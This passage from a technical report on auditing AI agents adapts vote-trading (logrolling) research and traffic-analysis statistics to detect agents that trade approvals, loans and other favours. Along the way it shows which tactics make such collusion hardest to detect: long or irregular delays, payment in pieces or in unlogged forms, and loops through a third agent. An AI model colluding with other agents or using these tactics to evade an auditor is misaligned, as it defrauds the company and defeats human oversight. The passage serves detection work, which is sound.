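In the cases so far, agent A has given B credits or work in return for approvals. If A also reviews some of B's requests, the two can trade approvals, and the auditor will find no transfer to compare with a decision. The records will contain only a long list of decisions in both directions, some more generous than the requests deserved. Legislators who trade votes, a practice called logrolling, leave a similar record, and researchers have developed ways to look for reciprocity across a whole voting history.

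### Why voters trade

Suppose three legislators vote on two bills, and each bill needs two votes to pass. The table shows what each legislator gains or loses if a bill passes.

| Legislator | Bill X | Bill Y | Both bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| 2 | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

If all three vote their own preferences, each bill fails two to one. But if legislator 2 votes for X and legislator 1 votes for Y in return, both bills pass. Legislators 1 and 2 each gain 3 points and legislator 3 loses 4, so the group gains 2. If legislator 3 lost 4 points from each bill instead of 2, the group would lose 2, but legislators 1 and 2 would have just as much reason to trade.

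The votes may also take place on different days. If X comes up on Monday and Y on Friday, legislator 1 already has what it wanted by Friday, and would end up with 5 points instead of 3 by breaking its promise. As in the favor game, the prospect of later trades can lead it to keep its promise anyway. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reviews a model in which patient legislators support each other's bills for this reason. It also describes laboratory experiments where people voted on a series of issues and could see how others had voted. Early issues passed more often than later ones, perhaps because voters had fewer chances left to be repaid for supporting the later ones.

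One trade can lead to others that leave everyone worse off. Casella and Macé describe a 1973 example by the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams, with three voters and six bills. Without trades, all six bills pass and each voter ends up with 2 points. Each pair of voters then makes one trade that defeats two bills. In each trade, both traders gain 2 points and the third voter loses 6. After all three trades, each voter has gained 4 points and lost 6, which leaves them with 0.

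Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, study when vote trading stops. They treat votes as ballots that change hands, and call an allocation of ballots stable if no group of voters can make another exchange that benefits all its members. They prove that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation. If voters trade only in pairs and never trade votes that don't affect the outcome, every sequence does. If groups of any size can trade, no other outcome would be better for everyone than the stable one, though a trade may still hurt voters outside it. These results assume that voters consider only their immediate gain. They also assume that trades are binding, which AI agents exchanging promises couldn't rely on.

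How often a vote trade benefits the whole group depends on how strongly the other voters feel about the issues. In *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, Jones (2024) calculated this for two voters who trade without knowing each other's preferences. With preferences from a US election survey, about 38.5 percent of trades helped the group. In artificial examples, the share ranged from zero, when most voters cared strongly about both issues, to about 95 percent in a deliberately skewed case.

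### How to find returned votes

A vote is worth buying only if it might change the result, so vote trading should be concentrated in close votes. Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, built a method on this idea. Earlier studies had relied on detailed knowledge of particular bills or legislators, while this method can use the entire voting record of a legislature:

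1. **Estimate preferences from lopsided votes.** Guerrero and Matter use votes with a margin of at least 20 percent, where legislators had little reason to trade and probably voted as they wished. From these votes, they estimate a position x̂ᵢ for each legislator i on a single scale.
2. **Predict each narrow vote.** A vote is narrow if the margin was five votes or fewer. The predicted probability that legislator i votes yes in roll call k is Qᵢₖ = Φ(x̂ᵢβₖ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and βₖ measures how the roll call divided legislators along the scale. For example, if x̂ᵢ is −1 and βₖ is 1.28, the probability is Φ(−1.28), or about 10 percent.
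3. **Mark the departures.** A yes vote counts as a departure if its predicted probability was no higher than a chosen threshold τ. Guerrero and Matter leave out unexpected no votes, because it is harder to tell who benefits from them.
4. **Identify who gained.** They treat each departure as a favor to the legislators who sponsored or cosponsored the bill. One vote can therefore count as a favor to several people.
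5. **Measure how many favors came back.** W is the total number of these favors. R is the number of legislators who did a favor for at least one colleague who also did one for them. The level of trading is t = 2R/W.
6. **Compare with chance.** They simulate the votes many times, with each departure occurring independently at its predicted probability, and take the average t from these simulations as t₀. The index of vote trading is then (t − t₀)/(1 − t₀).

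The index is zero if legislators return favors as often as they would by chance, and positive if they do so more often. Guerrero and Matter use 2R instead of the usual count of every returned favor because that count greatly overstated the number of real trades in their simulations.

### A worked example with four legislators

Suppose the first four steps produce ten departures among Reed, Soto, Tran and Unger, and each bill has only one sponsor:

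| Who departed | For Reed's bills | For Soto's bills | For Tran's bills | For Unger's bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed | – | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Soto | 2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Tran | 0 | 0 | – | 2 |
| Unger | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |

Reed and Soto did favors for each other, and so did Tran and Unger. Reed's favor to Tran and Unger's favor to Soto went unreturned. All four legislators have at least one partner who returned a favor, so R = 4 and W = 10, which gives

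t = (2 × 4)/10 = 0.8

To calculate t₀ by hand, we can simplify the null model and assume that each of the ten departures was equally likely to fall in any of the 12 available cells. The average value of t is then 0.585, so the index is

(0.8 − 0.585)/(1 − 0.585) ≈ 0.52

All four legislators would have a returned favor in 30 percent of random arrangements. With so few people, coincidence often produces what looks like a returned favor, so a high index like this one is weak evidence of trading without a significance test.

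t also depends on the length of the record. R can't exceed the number of legislators, while W grows as they cast more votes. If these four made 100 departures, t could be at most 0.08, even if they repaid every favor. So t doesn't measure the share of votes that legislators traded, and it is meaningful only when compared with a t₀ from the same record.

### Vote trading in the US Congress

Guerrero and Matter applied the method to more than 9 million votes cast in Congress over 40 years, using 10,000 simulations for each threshold. After calculating the index, they kept only the returned favors that both sides would have gained from according to their model. They treat these as trades:

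| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Average index, with 95% confidence interval | 0.019 ± 0.008 | 0.008 ± 0.002 |
| Legislators involved | 140 (37%) | 538 (31%) |
| Bills involved | 173 (6.0%) | 228 (2.1%) |
| Traded votes | 810 (0.07% of all votes) | 4,114 (0.05%) |
| Share of those votes traded between parties | 63% | 42% |
| Average trades per partnership | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| Average time between the two votes | 4.8 years | 4.2 years |

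Reciprocity was somewhat stronger in the Senate than in the House. Senators serve six-year terms and House members serve two-year terms, so this fits the idea that vote trading depends on long relationships. Trading declined in both chambers in recent congresses as the parties moved further apart, but this doesn't show that polarization caused the decline.

The index values are small, and they are averages over only the thresholds at which the index was positive and statistically significant. Guerrero and Matter found positive, significant values only at lower thresholds, where a yes vote was less likely than a no vote. At higher thresholds, too many ordinary votes count as departures.

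The average time between votes also doesn't measure how long legislators waited for repayment. Guerrero and Matter couldn't tell which vote repaid which, so they averaged over every possible pairing of two legislators' votes. If two senators traded favors in 1990 and again in 2000, each time repaying within a week, two of the four possible pairings would be about ten years apart, and the average would be about five years.

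The method can test whether reciprocity in the whole record exceeds what chance would produce, but Guerrero and Matter say they can't tell whether every returned favor in their network was a real trade. They advise particular caution about legislators with few trades. The method can also miss trades, including deals between groups and deals made before a bill reaches a vote. In *Quantifying Vote Trading Through Network Reciprocity*, a later version of the work, Guerrero and Matter checked the method on simulated legislatures with and without vote trading.

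### Shared interests that the prediction misses

The comparison with chance assumes that departures are independent once we account for each legislator's position on the scale. But two members from opposing parties might both represent areas that depend on fishing, and each might vote for the other's fishing bills against the prediction. The method would count this as reciprocity even if they had never spoken. Guerrero and Matter cite research showing that a single scale explains over 70 percent of the variation in congressional votes, so many such interests could affect the rest.

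Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini (2023) reduce this problem in *Logrolling in Congress* by comparing votes on the same bill. The House often holds several roll calls on one bill, for instance on amendments. Using House votes from 2005 to 2015, they looked at members who had graduated from the same school or university within four years of each other. Members were more likely to vote a certain way when most of their fellow alumni did. A shared interest in the bill as a whole can't explain a difference between two votes on it, although the alumni may have agreed about a particular amendment.

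Members followed their fellow alumni most when the subject was outside their own agenda and not a priority for their party, state delegation or committee colleagues. We would expect this from vote trading, because legislators give up the least when they trade votes on subjects they don't care about. Battaglini and colleagues write that a member may be 55 times more likely to follow fellow alumni in this situation than when the vote matters both to the member and to one of those groups. The ratio is probably this large because the influence was close to zero in the second case.

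The votes didn't seem to help either the legislators who gave support or those who received it pass more of their own agenda, but both groups were more likely to be promoted, for example to a powerful committee or a leadership post. If a legislator returns the favor by supporting a promotion, a search for returned votes will miss it. An auditor of AI agents who looks only at approvals could miss similar favors. For example, B might approve A's requests, and A might later recommend B for a role with a larger budget.

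### Agents that approve each other's work

To apply Guerrero and Matter's approach to agents, the auditor must first predict each decision from the merits alone. The prediction can come from the decisions of reviewers that have never dealt with the requester. If they approve 40 percent of similar requests, the predicted probability of approval, q, is 0.4. The auditor can use clear-cut requests, like lopsided votes, to estimate how strict a reviewer is in general. An agent has something to trade only on borderline requests.

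Agent i's unexplained leniency toward agent j is then the number of j's borderline requests that i approved, minus the number predicted:

Eᵢⱼ = Σ(aₖ − qₖ)

where aₖ is 1 if i approved request k and 0 otherwise. The auditor should also subtract i's average leniency toward all agents. Otherwise, two agents that are generous to everyone will look like trading partners.

To test for reciprocity, the auditor checks whether agents are unusually lenient toward those that are unusually lenient toward them. With few agents and thousands of decisions, the correlation between Eᵢⱼ and Eⱼᵢ is a better measure than t, because t would be close to its maximum.

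Suppose 20 agents review each other's work, which makes 190 pairs. Each agent has reviewed 30 borderline requests from every other agent, and each request had a 40 percent chance of approval on the merits, so we expect 12 approvals in each direction. If 20 of the pairs trade favors, with each agent giving its partner an average of four extra approvals, the correlation between approvals in the two directions would be about 0.17 across all 190 pairs. Without reciprocity, the expected correlation would be zero, with a standard error of about 0.07, so an auditor would have a reasonable chance of detecting the trading.

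Identifying the pairs involved would be harder. The auditor could list every pair in which both agents gave at least four extra approvals. On average, the list would contain about eight pairs, of which six or seven would have a bargain and one or two would qualify by chance. It would also miss more than half of the 20 guilty pairs. The auditor could tell the company with some confidence that its agents were trading approvals, but would need other evidence before accusing A and B.

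Even the general claim depends on predicting each reviewer's decisions well. Copies of one model may favor each other's work without exchanging favors, so the auditor should make these predictions with a new copy of the reviewer's model, as in section five. Two agents on the same project may also understand each other's requests better than an outsider does, so the new copy would need the same project documents, but no record of favors between the agents.

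### When the balance stays too even

A chip strategy leaves another trace, because it keeps the favor balance within fixed limits. Independent favors have no such limits.

Suppose A and B help each other whenever they can, and each is equally likely to do the next favor. Each favor changes A's balance by +1 or −1, so the change has mean 0 and variance 1. Since the favors are independent, their variances add, and after n favors the balance has variance n and standard deviation √n.

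If the favors are independent, the balance after 400 of them has a standard deviation of 20. If A and B had each started with five chips, the balance would never have gone beyond ±5. A final balance within ±5 is only weak evidence of such an arrangement, because an independent balance would also end there about 20 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore track the balance after each favor. Over 400 favors, an independent balance would typically reach about 25 in one direction or the other, and would stay within ±5 throughout in only about one in 850,000 records.

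| Favors recorded | Standard deviation of an independent balance | Chance that it never leaves ±5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5 | 44% |
| 100 | 10 | 4% |
| 200 | 14 | 0.1% |
| 400 | 20 | 0.0001% |

For a limit of B favors in each direction, the chance after n favors is approximately (4/π) · cosⁿ(π/(2B + 2)), so it shrinks by a constant factor with every additional favor. The evidence is therefore weak at first but can become very convincing as the record grows. In the favor game with p = 0.1, the two players together do one favor every five periods, so 400 favors would take 2,000 periods, or more than five years if a period is a day. The test is therefore more useful for agents that deal with each other many times a day.

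The auditor may not know the starting balance, because the agents could have traded favors before the records began. In that case, it is better to measure the difference between the highest and lowest balances. Limits of ±5 allow a difference of at most 10. If the favors were independent, the balance would stay within a range that narrow for 400 favors in only about 1 of every 120,000 records.

If the auditor overlooks one favor in ten at random, the recorded balance of agents with a chip strategy will drift from the true one by about 6 over 400 favors (√(400 × 0.1 × 0.9)). The recorded balance may then exceed ±5, but it will usually stay much closer to zero than if the favors were independent. Favors of unequal value cause a larger problem, because a simple count drifts if the agents use an exchange rate such as three loans for one approval. The auditor can try several exchange rates and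 choose the one that gives the narrowest band, but must do the same with the simulated records, because choosing the best rate makes even random records look more balanced.

### Fair scheduling can look like a bargain

A very even balance is strong evidence against independent favors, but the company may have created it. For example, its scheduler might send each request for help to whichever agent has helped less so far. The balance between two agents would then stay within ±1, even if neither agent remembered the other.

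The agents' workloads can have a similar effect. Suppose A is idle early in the week and lends credits to B three times, and B is idle later in the week and lends to A three times. A's balance rises to +3 and returns to zero every week. After 400 favors, or about 67 weeks, it has always stayed between 0 and +3, although each agent simply lent credits whenever it had some to spare.

To allow for this, the auditor can keep the agents' real schedule in the null model, as in section four. The simulated agents help with the same overall probability as the real ones but ignore the balance. If the simulated balance is just as even, the schedule explains the result.

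If the scheduler itself responds to the balance, the company could have it assign requests at random for a while. The balance between ordinary helpers would then begin to wander. Agents using a chip strategy would have to turn down requests whenever they reached a limit, which would keep their balance from passing it. This test wouldn't rule out gratitude, because an agent that becomes more willing to help after receiving help also pulls the balance back toward zero. But gratitude would probably do so gradually, and not only at a fixed limit.

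### Favors returned through a third agent

Both tests look for favors returned directly. Suppose A approves B's weak requests, B approves C's, and C approves A's. If each agent has done 50 favors, each has also received 50, but none has returned a favor to the agent that helped it. In Guerrero and Matter's terms, W is 150 and R is zero, so t is zero and the index is negative. Guerrero and Matter interpret a negative index as a sign that legislators avoid reciprocity, which would be wrong here.

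Agents might repay favors through a third agent, so that A helps B, B helps C, and C helps A. They might do this to avoid detection, or because they can't repay each other directly. For example, B can't repay A with a favorable review if A never submits anything that B reviews. A loop is harder to sustain than a direct exchange. If B stops helping C, A may not notice until C stops helping A, and A then can't tell whether B or C broke the agreement. The agents would need a shared record of favors, or a chip that they can exchange for them. B would give A the chip for a favor, A would give it to C for another, and C would give it back to B for a third.

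People seem to feel they owe a favor to the particular person who helped them. Fong, in *The Preference for Reciprocity in Congress*, found that legislators supported their party's program more after they received a prestigious committee assignment, but that this effect diminished once the party leader who made the assignment left office. Fong also found evidence that legislators repay favors when they are about to leave and have little to gain from it. If AI agents treat favors the same way, loops will be rarer than direct exchanges. In the games described in section three, models likewise responded more to their own dealings with a partner than to how that partner had treated others. But agents that share notes might easily keep a shared account of favors.

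For the auditor, the main difficulty is the number of possible loops. With N agents, the number of different loops with k members is

N! / [k · (N − k)!]

There are N!/(N − k)! ways to choose k agents in order, and each loop appears k times among them because it can start with any of its members. Direction matters, so three agents can form two different loops.

| Agents | Pairs | Loops of three | Loops of four |
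|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 240 | 1,260 |
| 20 | 190 | 2,280 | 29,070 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 323,400 | 23,527,350 |

Ten agents can form more than 1.1 million loops of all lengths. Among 20 agents, a test with a 1 percent false alarm rate would flag about two innocent pairs but about 23 innocent loops of three. The auditor therefore needs much stronger evidence before flagging a loop.

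Starting with the agents' total balances is easier. In the example, A has done B 50 favors and received none back. If the favors were independent and the two agents equally active, the balance between them would have a standard deviation of only about 7. Yet A's total balance with all agents is zero. Large balances between pairs, combined with small total balances that stay within limits over time, suggest that favors may be going around in a loop. The auditor then needs to test only the loops that follow the one-sided pairs.

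An ordinary division of labor can produce the same pattern. If A reviews B's code, B reviews C's and C reviews A's, all the approvals must go in one direction, and a lenient group of reviewers will seem to be trading favors. An interruption can help distinguish the two. Suppose an outage prevents C from approving anything for a month, while A and B work normally. If A was lenient to B because it liked B's work, the outage gives it no reason to change. If A starts rejecting B's weak requests after C's approvals stop, and becomes lenient again once they resume, A's leniency toward B probably depends on what C does for A.

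## Why longer delays weaken the evidence

If B may take up to D days to repay a loan, the auditor has to count B's favorable decisions over the D days after each loan. A longer window includes more favorable decisions unrelated to the loan, which make the approvals B gave in return for it harder to detect (see section four).

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing single-step tasks. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used such tasks in *Colosseum* to test AI agents for collusion, partly so that delayed effects could not blur the results. Auditors of working agents can't choose the tasks, so they have to use the records available.

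### How the signal shrinks

Suppose A makes K transfers and, in return for each, receives one extra favorable decision within D days. Unrelated favorable decisions occur λ times a day on average.

1. The K windows cover KD days in total, so we expect them to contain λKD unrelated decisions.
2. If those decisions arrive independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or √(λKD).
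3. The arrangement adds K decisions. Dividing this excess by the standard deviation gives

z = K/√(λKD) = √(K/(λD))

z is the number of standard deviations by which the arrangement raises the count. A single planned test with a 5 percent false alarm rate requires a z of about 1.64. For 20 loans and the usual base rate of 0.2 a day, the results are:

| Longest delay D | Unrelated decisions expected | With 20 purchased decisions | z | Chance of detection | Share of decisions in the windows that A bought |
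|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 | 24 | 10 | nearly 100% | 83% |
| 10 days | 40 | 60 | 3.2 | about 90% | 33% |
| 30 days | 120 | 140 | 1.8 | about 55% | 14% |
| 90 days | 360 | 380 | 1.1 | about 27% | 5% |

Agent A buys 20 approvals in every row, but the number of unrelated approvals around them grows from four to 360. The auditor needs ten times as many transfers to make up for a delay ten times as long.

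The last column equals 1/(1 + λD), so it doesn't depend on the number of transfers. With enough loans, an auditor could become confident that B repays A within ninety days. But each loan would still have about 19 approvals in its window, and the auditor could not tell from timing alone which one A had paid for.

### When windows overlap or decisions come in bursts

The formula requires windows that don't overlap, so twenty ninety-day windows need a record of 1,800 days, or almost five years. If A instead made its 20 loans at random times in the 180-day record from section four, about 60 days would lie outside all the ten-day windows, but only about nine would lie outside all the ninety-day windows. Nearly all of those nine would come before the first loan. The auditor would have almost no days outside the windows to use in estimating the base rate.

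Overlapping windows also count the same decisions more than once. Suppose A makes its loans in two batches of ten. The ten-day windows then cover only 20 days, and every approval on those days counts ten times. The expected count without an arrangement is still 40, but each approval now adds ten to the actual count. A test that ignored the overlap would give a false alarm about 21 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

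To avoid double counting, an auditor might count only how many loans were followed by at least one approval. Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2015), in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*, used counts of this kind to study whether floods trigger epidemics. The method suits short windows. At B's base rate, a ten-day window contains at least one unrelated approval 86 percent of the time, so in about 5 percent of innocent records, all 20 loans would be followed by an approval. With thirty-day windows, the same would be true of 95 percent of innocent records. Donges and colleagues warn that their formulas require windows much shorter than the typical gap between events, and they use simulations when that condition fails.

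Decisions may also come in bursts. In *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?*, Scharwächter and Müller (2020) expected such clustering in daily counts of social media posts and pointed out that a test has to allow for it. If B approves A's requests four at a time, the variance of the count is four times as large and z is half as large, so the auditor needs four times as many loans to reach the same z.

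In one large set of records, AI agents worked in bursts. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analyzed the logs of a small German wiki that thousands of agents had used as a message board for about six weeks. Murtuza tested whether pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours came from different agents more often than chance would predict. The first result seemed to show strong coordination only because the sample had already excluded pairs by the same agent.

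In the corrected test, 88.6 percent of the 27,162 pairs of edits were by two different agents, which was significantly less than chance would predict. The main pattern was single agents editing the same page several times in a row. The agents were also coordinating, since 31.6 percent of all edits contained the kind of language they used to pass on information, but the overall timing test did not reveal this. The test was sensitive to a few busy pages. Adding back eight general pages, including what was probably the front page, would have increased the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513.

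Experiments on agents have the same difficulty. *Sticky Collusion* (2026), a study of whether collusion between agents persists after the incentive for it ends, notes that episodes within a run are not independent.

An auditor can keep the bursts in the null model by sliding A's whole series of loans forward by a random number of days, wrapping it around the end of the record, and counting again. This changes how the loans line up with B's decisions but leaves most of each agent's own rhythm intact. If both agents follow a weekly schedule, the auditor should slide the series by whole weeks. A 26-week record allows only 25 such shifts, so even the strongest possible result, in which the real record has the highest count of the 26, would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time.

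### When the auditor doesn't know the lag

A long delay is not hard to detect if it is always the same. If B repaid every loan exactly 23 days later, an auditor who knew this could use a one-day window on the 23rd day, and z would be 10 again. Donges and colleagues include a lag in their method for this purpose.

An auditor who didn't know the lag could test each of the ninety days after a loan. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5 percent, the auditor must limit each test's rate to 5/90 of a percent. This adjustment, called the Bonferroni correction, raises the required z from 1.64 to about 3.3. Twenty purchased approvals, each coming the same number of days after a loan, would still stand out easily.

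Delays will be much less regular when agents wait for an opportunity to repay. In the favor game from section two, opportunities arise at random, so an average wait of 23 days could include a wait of two days for one loan and sixty for another. If the waits follow an exponential distribution, the usual model for this kind of randomness, the best single window is about 29 days long and catches 72 percent of the repayments. With 20 loans, z is only 1.3.

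The auditor probably won't know the best window either. A ninety-day period contains 4,095 possible windows, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would require a z of about 4.2. That is too strict, because many of the windows overlap and give similar results. It is better to search the same windows in thousands of simulated records without an arrangement and note the highest z in each. The auditor can then see how often chance produces a z as high as the highest in the real record.

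The evidence is also weaker if the auditor doesn't know who acts first. *A Coincidence Null Test for Poisson-Distributed Events* (2020) includes a factor of two in its formula because the search covers both before and after the time of interest. If A might pay either before or after a decision, the windows must extend in both directions and contain twice as many unrelated decisions. For a ten-day delay, this reduces z from 3.2 to 2.2.

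### Payment in pieces

Suppose A pays for each approval with ten small loans instead of one large one. There are now 200 loans for the same 20 purchased approvals. If the windows don't overlap, only 20 of them contain a purchased approval, but all 200 contain unrelated ones. For payments in m pieces, the formula becomes

z = √(K/(mλD))

where K is still the number of purchased approvals. With ten pieces, z falls from 10 to 3.2 for a one-day delay and from 3.2 to 1.0 for a ten-day delay. The auditor could recover some of this loss by treating a series of small loans as a single payment. But the records may not show where one series ends and another begins, and every grouping that the auditor tries is another test.

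B could also repay a large loan in pieces. B might raise the chance of approving each of A's next ten requests by 10 percentage points, instead of approving one request that it would have refused. The expected gain to A is still one approval. But if A makes a request every two days, the repayment takes 20 days, and z for 20 loans is about 2.2.

This second arrangement also makes each decision look less suspicious. A reviewer that usually approves 40 percent of such requests approves 50 percent after a loan, so most of those approvals would have happened anyway.

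### Payment in another form

Suppose B can repay A in four ways: approving a request, increasing A's budget, giving A early access to data, or doing some of A's work. B also does each of these an average of 0.2 times a day for unrelated reasons.

If B always uses the same kind of repayment but the auditor doesn't know which, the auditor can test all four kinds separately. This raises the required z only from 1.64 to about 2.2. If B uses all four equally often, each test covers only a quarter of the repayments, and for a ten-day delay z falls from 3.2 to 0.8. Counting all four kinds together gives a z of 1.6, because the auditor finds every repayment but also counts four times as many unrelated favors.

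Pooling works only for favors that appear in the logs. If the company doesn't record early access or help with work, half of the repayments are missing from the count, and collecting logs over a longer period won't recover them. The auditor would have to use other evidence, such as the agents' notes or the time they spent on each task.

### Searching among many agents

Many auditors will have no particular pair of agents in mind. Fifty agents form 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs, since A paying B is different from B paying A. If an auditor tested each pair with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the tests would flag about 122 innocent pairs.

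To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent, each test can have a false alarm rate of only about 0.002 percent, which requires a z of about 4.1. The number of transfers that gives an expected z of this size is

K = z²λD

For a ninety-day delay, K is 4.1² × 0.2 × 90, or about 300.

| Longest delay | Transfers needed for one planned test | Transfers needed when searching 2,450 pairs |
|---|---|---|
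| 10 days | about 6 | about 34 |
| 30 days | about 17 | about 100 |
| 90 days | about 49 | about 300 |

These numbers give the auditor only about an even chance of detecting the arrangement, because the actual count will fall below its expected value roughly half the time. For an 80 percent chance, the auditor needs about 440 transfers in the search with a ninety-day delay.

No pair of agents could meet the conditions behind the last row, because three hundred separate ninety-day windows would take 74 years. In any real record the windows would overlap heavily, so the auditor would need a base rate from some other source.

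If the auditor also tries 90 lags and four kinds of favors, the number of tests rises 360-fold to 882,000, and the required z rises to about 5.3. For a window of a given length, meeting that threshold takes only about two thirds more transfers, so a wide search is less of an obstacle than a long, irregular delay.

These z values assume a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for small counts. When we expect four unrelated decisions, a z above 4.1 means at least 13 decisions. The chance of that is about 0.03 percent under a Poisson distribution, 13 times the chance under a normal distribution. The auditor should use the exact Poisson probability when counts are small.

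### The same loss in studies of share prices

Financial economists have measured how much a long window weakens a test. In an event study, they compare share returns around events such as mergers or stock splits with the returns they would normally expect. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, counted 565 papers with such studies in five leading journals from 1974 to 2000. About 200 used windows of a year or more.

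Noise in share prices accumulates much as unrelated approvals do. If daily returns are independent, the variance of their total is proportional to the number of days. An effect of a given size therefore has a z-score proportional to √(N/L), where N is the number of companies and L is the window's length.

Kothari and Warner illustrate this with an event that changes share prices by 10 percent. If the whole change happens on one known day, a sample of six companies is enough to detect it almost every time. If it happens gradually over six months, a sample of 200 companies detects it only about 65 percent of the time. With the daily volatility they use, z is about 4.6 in the first case and 2.4 in the second, although the second sample is 33 times as large. They also cite tests in which a sample of 200 companies typically detected a 25 percent change over five years less than half of the time.

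Long windows also make false alarms more common, because companies' windows overlap and the same economic conditions affect all of them. If N companies' returns have an average correlation of ρ, a test that ignores this overstates z by a factor of

√(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For 100 companies and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.73, and a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent would give a false alarm about 26 percent of the time. *Measuring long-horizon security price performance* (Kothari and Warner, 1997) reports simulations in which some tests covering several years gave false alarms more than 30 percent of the time, also at a nominal rate of 5 percent.

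Random resampling doesn't always solve this problem. Companies that merge in the same year may resemble each other in ways that a random group of companies would not. Kothari and Warner describe criticism of resampling methods that ignore these similarities. An auditor who scatters B's approvals at random can make the same mistake if several of A's loans fell in one unusually busy month.

### When conditions drift

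A test's accuracy depends on its estimate of what would have happened anyway. For share prices, this estimate is the normal return, about 0.05 percent a day. Misjudging a company's risk by half would change the daily estimate by about 0.025 percentage points, which hardly matters when the event moves the price by 1 percent or more. Over a year, the same error adds up to about six percentage points. Kothari and Warner call risk adjustment the "Achilles heel" of multi-year tests.

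The base rate has the same role in an audit. Each window contains λD unrelated decisions and one purchased decision, so underestimating the base rate by a proportion of 1/(λD) creates the appearance of a complete arrangement:

| Longest delay | Increase in the base rate that looks like one purchased decision per loan |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 500% |
| 10 days | 50% |
| 30 days | 17% |
| 90 days | 5.6% |

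With a one-day delay, the base rate would have to be six times as high as the auditor thought, but with a ninety-day delay, a rise from 0.2 to 0.211 decisions a day would be enough. A change that small could easily come from a new version of B's model, better requests from A, or a slightly larger budget for B to distribute.

More data makes this problem worse. If the auditor underestimates the base rate by a proportion ε, an innocent record has an expected z of

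ε√(λKD)

With an error of 5 percent and a ninety-day delay, the ratio of the error to the random noise is 0.9 for 20 loans and 3.7 for 300. Random noise shrinks relative to the count as the sample grows, but the error does not, so it stands out more. Longer records also leave more time for conditions to change.

Section five's comparison with other agents' requests removes the effect of any change in B's leniency toward everyone, but it adds random noise. If the comparison includes as many decisions as the windows after A's loans, z falls by a factor of about 1.4, though a larger group of other agents reduces this loss. The comparison also can't correct for changes that affect only A, such as an improvement in A's work.

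### Single links and lasting relationships

People who study anonymous message systems have examined a similar problem that observers face. Some of these systems use a mix, a server that collects messages from many senders, changes their appearance, and sends them out in batches. Someone watching the server can see who sent and received messages in each batch, but not who wrote to whom.

Danezis's *Statistical Disclosure Attacks* shows that averaging over many batches of messages can still reveal a person's regular contacts. Suppose Alice is one of 1,000 users, each batch contains 50 messages, and Alice sends one message per batch to one of five contacts. A single batch reveals very little, but after 100 such batches, each of her contacts will have received about 25 messages and each other user about five.

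The difference grows in proportion to the number of batches, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. An observer needs about 39 batches to identify one of Alice's contacts with 95 percent confidence if she has five contacts, and about 109 if she spreads her messages over ten, according to Danezis's formula. An auditor similarly needs more observations when an agent divides its payments among several recipients or into several kinds of favors.

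Delay also makes it harder to link individual senders and recipients in anonymous messaging. Some mixes, which are relays that hide who is messaging whom, can hold a message back for several rounds. According to *A Least Squares Approach to the Static Traffic Analysis* (2019), this greatly increases the number of possible recipients. The paper also describes a method of estimating users' habits that can be adapted to such delays.

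Danezis shows how an observer who knows Alice's regular contacts can estimate who received a particular message. This is less useful to the auditor, because knowing that A regularly pays B helps to rule out other recipients but doesn't distinguish between B's 19 approvals in a ninety-day window. For that, the auditor needs information about the approvals themselves, such as whether an independent reviewer would have refused the request.

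### What helps the auditor

A relationship that lasts longer gives the auditor more data. If A keeps making loans at the same rate and the base rate is stable, a record four times as long doubles z. The longer record helps only if the company has kept the old logs and the auditor can correct for drift.

The auditor can also combine evidence from both directions. If A and B both make loans and both repay them with approvals, a z of 1.8 in each direction gives a combined z of about 2.6, provided the two scores are independent. In research on anonymous messages, *Two-sided Statistical Disclosure Attack* (Danezis, Diaz and Troncoso, 2007) similarly found in simulations that including replies gave better results than previous methods.

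An investigator could also pool many pairs of agents, as Donges and colleagues did with countries. Suppose all 2,450 pairs have 20 loans each, and 5 percent of the pairs have an arrangement with a ninety-day delay. The combined z would be about 2.6, although no single pair would stand out reliably. But the 2,450 purchased approvals would be mixed with about 882,000 unrelated ones, so an error of only 0.3 percent in the base rate could produce the same excess.

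Impatience also limits how long a favor can remain unpaid. Anonymous message systems face a similar limit. *Understanding the Effects of Real-World Behavior in Statistical Disclosure Attacks* (2019) gives users' limited tolerance for delay as one reason these systems can't be perfectly anonymous. For agents, the longest acceptable wait depends on the discount factor, as section two showed, and the company's own records can help estimate that factor. If 2 percent of working relationships between agents end each day, the daily discount factor can't be higher than 0.98. An agent that is sure of a repayment worth three times what it gave up for the favor should then wait no more than 54 days.

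The auditor could use this limit to avoid searching much longer lags, but the limit depends on how much the agents value the favors. If the repayment is worth ten times the cost, the longest wait rises to 114 days. Agents may also exceed the limit if they fail to act in their own interest or keep helping each other out of habit.

Reducing the number of unrelated decisions can help more than extending the record. Suppose the new copy of B's model from section five reviews every request that B approved. If the copy would have approved nine tenths of the unrelated requests, the auditor can set those aside, and the base rate for the rest falls from 0.2 to 0.02 a day. If the copy would also have refused every request that B approved in return for A's loans, z for 20 loans and a ninety-day delay rises from 1.1 to 3.3. Ten times as many loans would give the same gain. In practice the gain will be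 smaller, because the copy will also approve some of the requests that B approved in return for loans.

Finally, a delay hides the link between a loan and its repayment, but the extra approvals remain in the record. If B repays A with 20 extra approvals over 180 days, we expect B to make 56 favorable decisions for A instead of 36. An auditor who knows the base rate from another source would find a z-score of 3.3, however long each repayment took within that period. The auditor could conclude that B had favored A more than expected, but not that the loans were the reason.

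## Cases in which delayed repayment was detected

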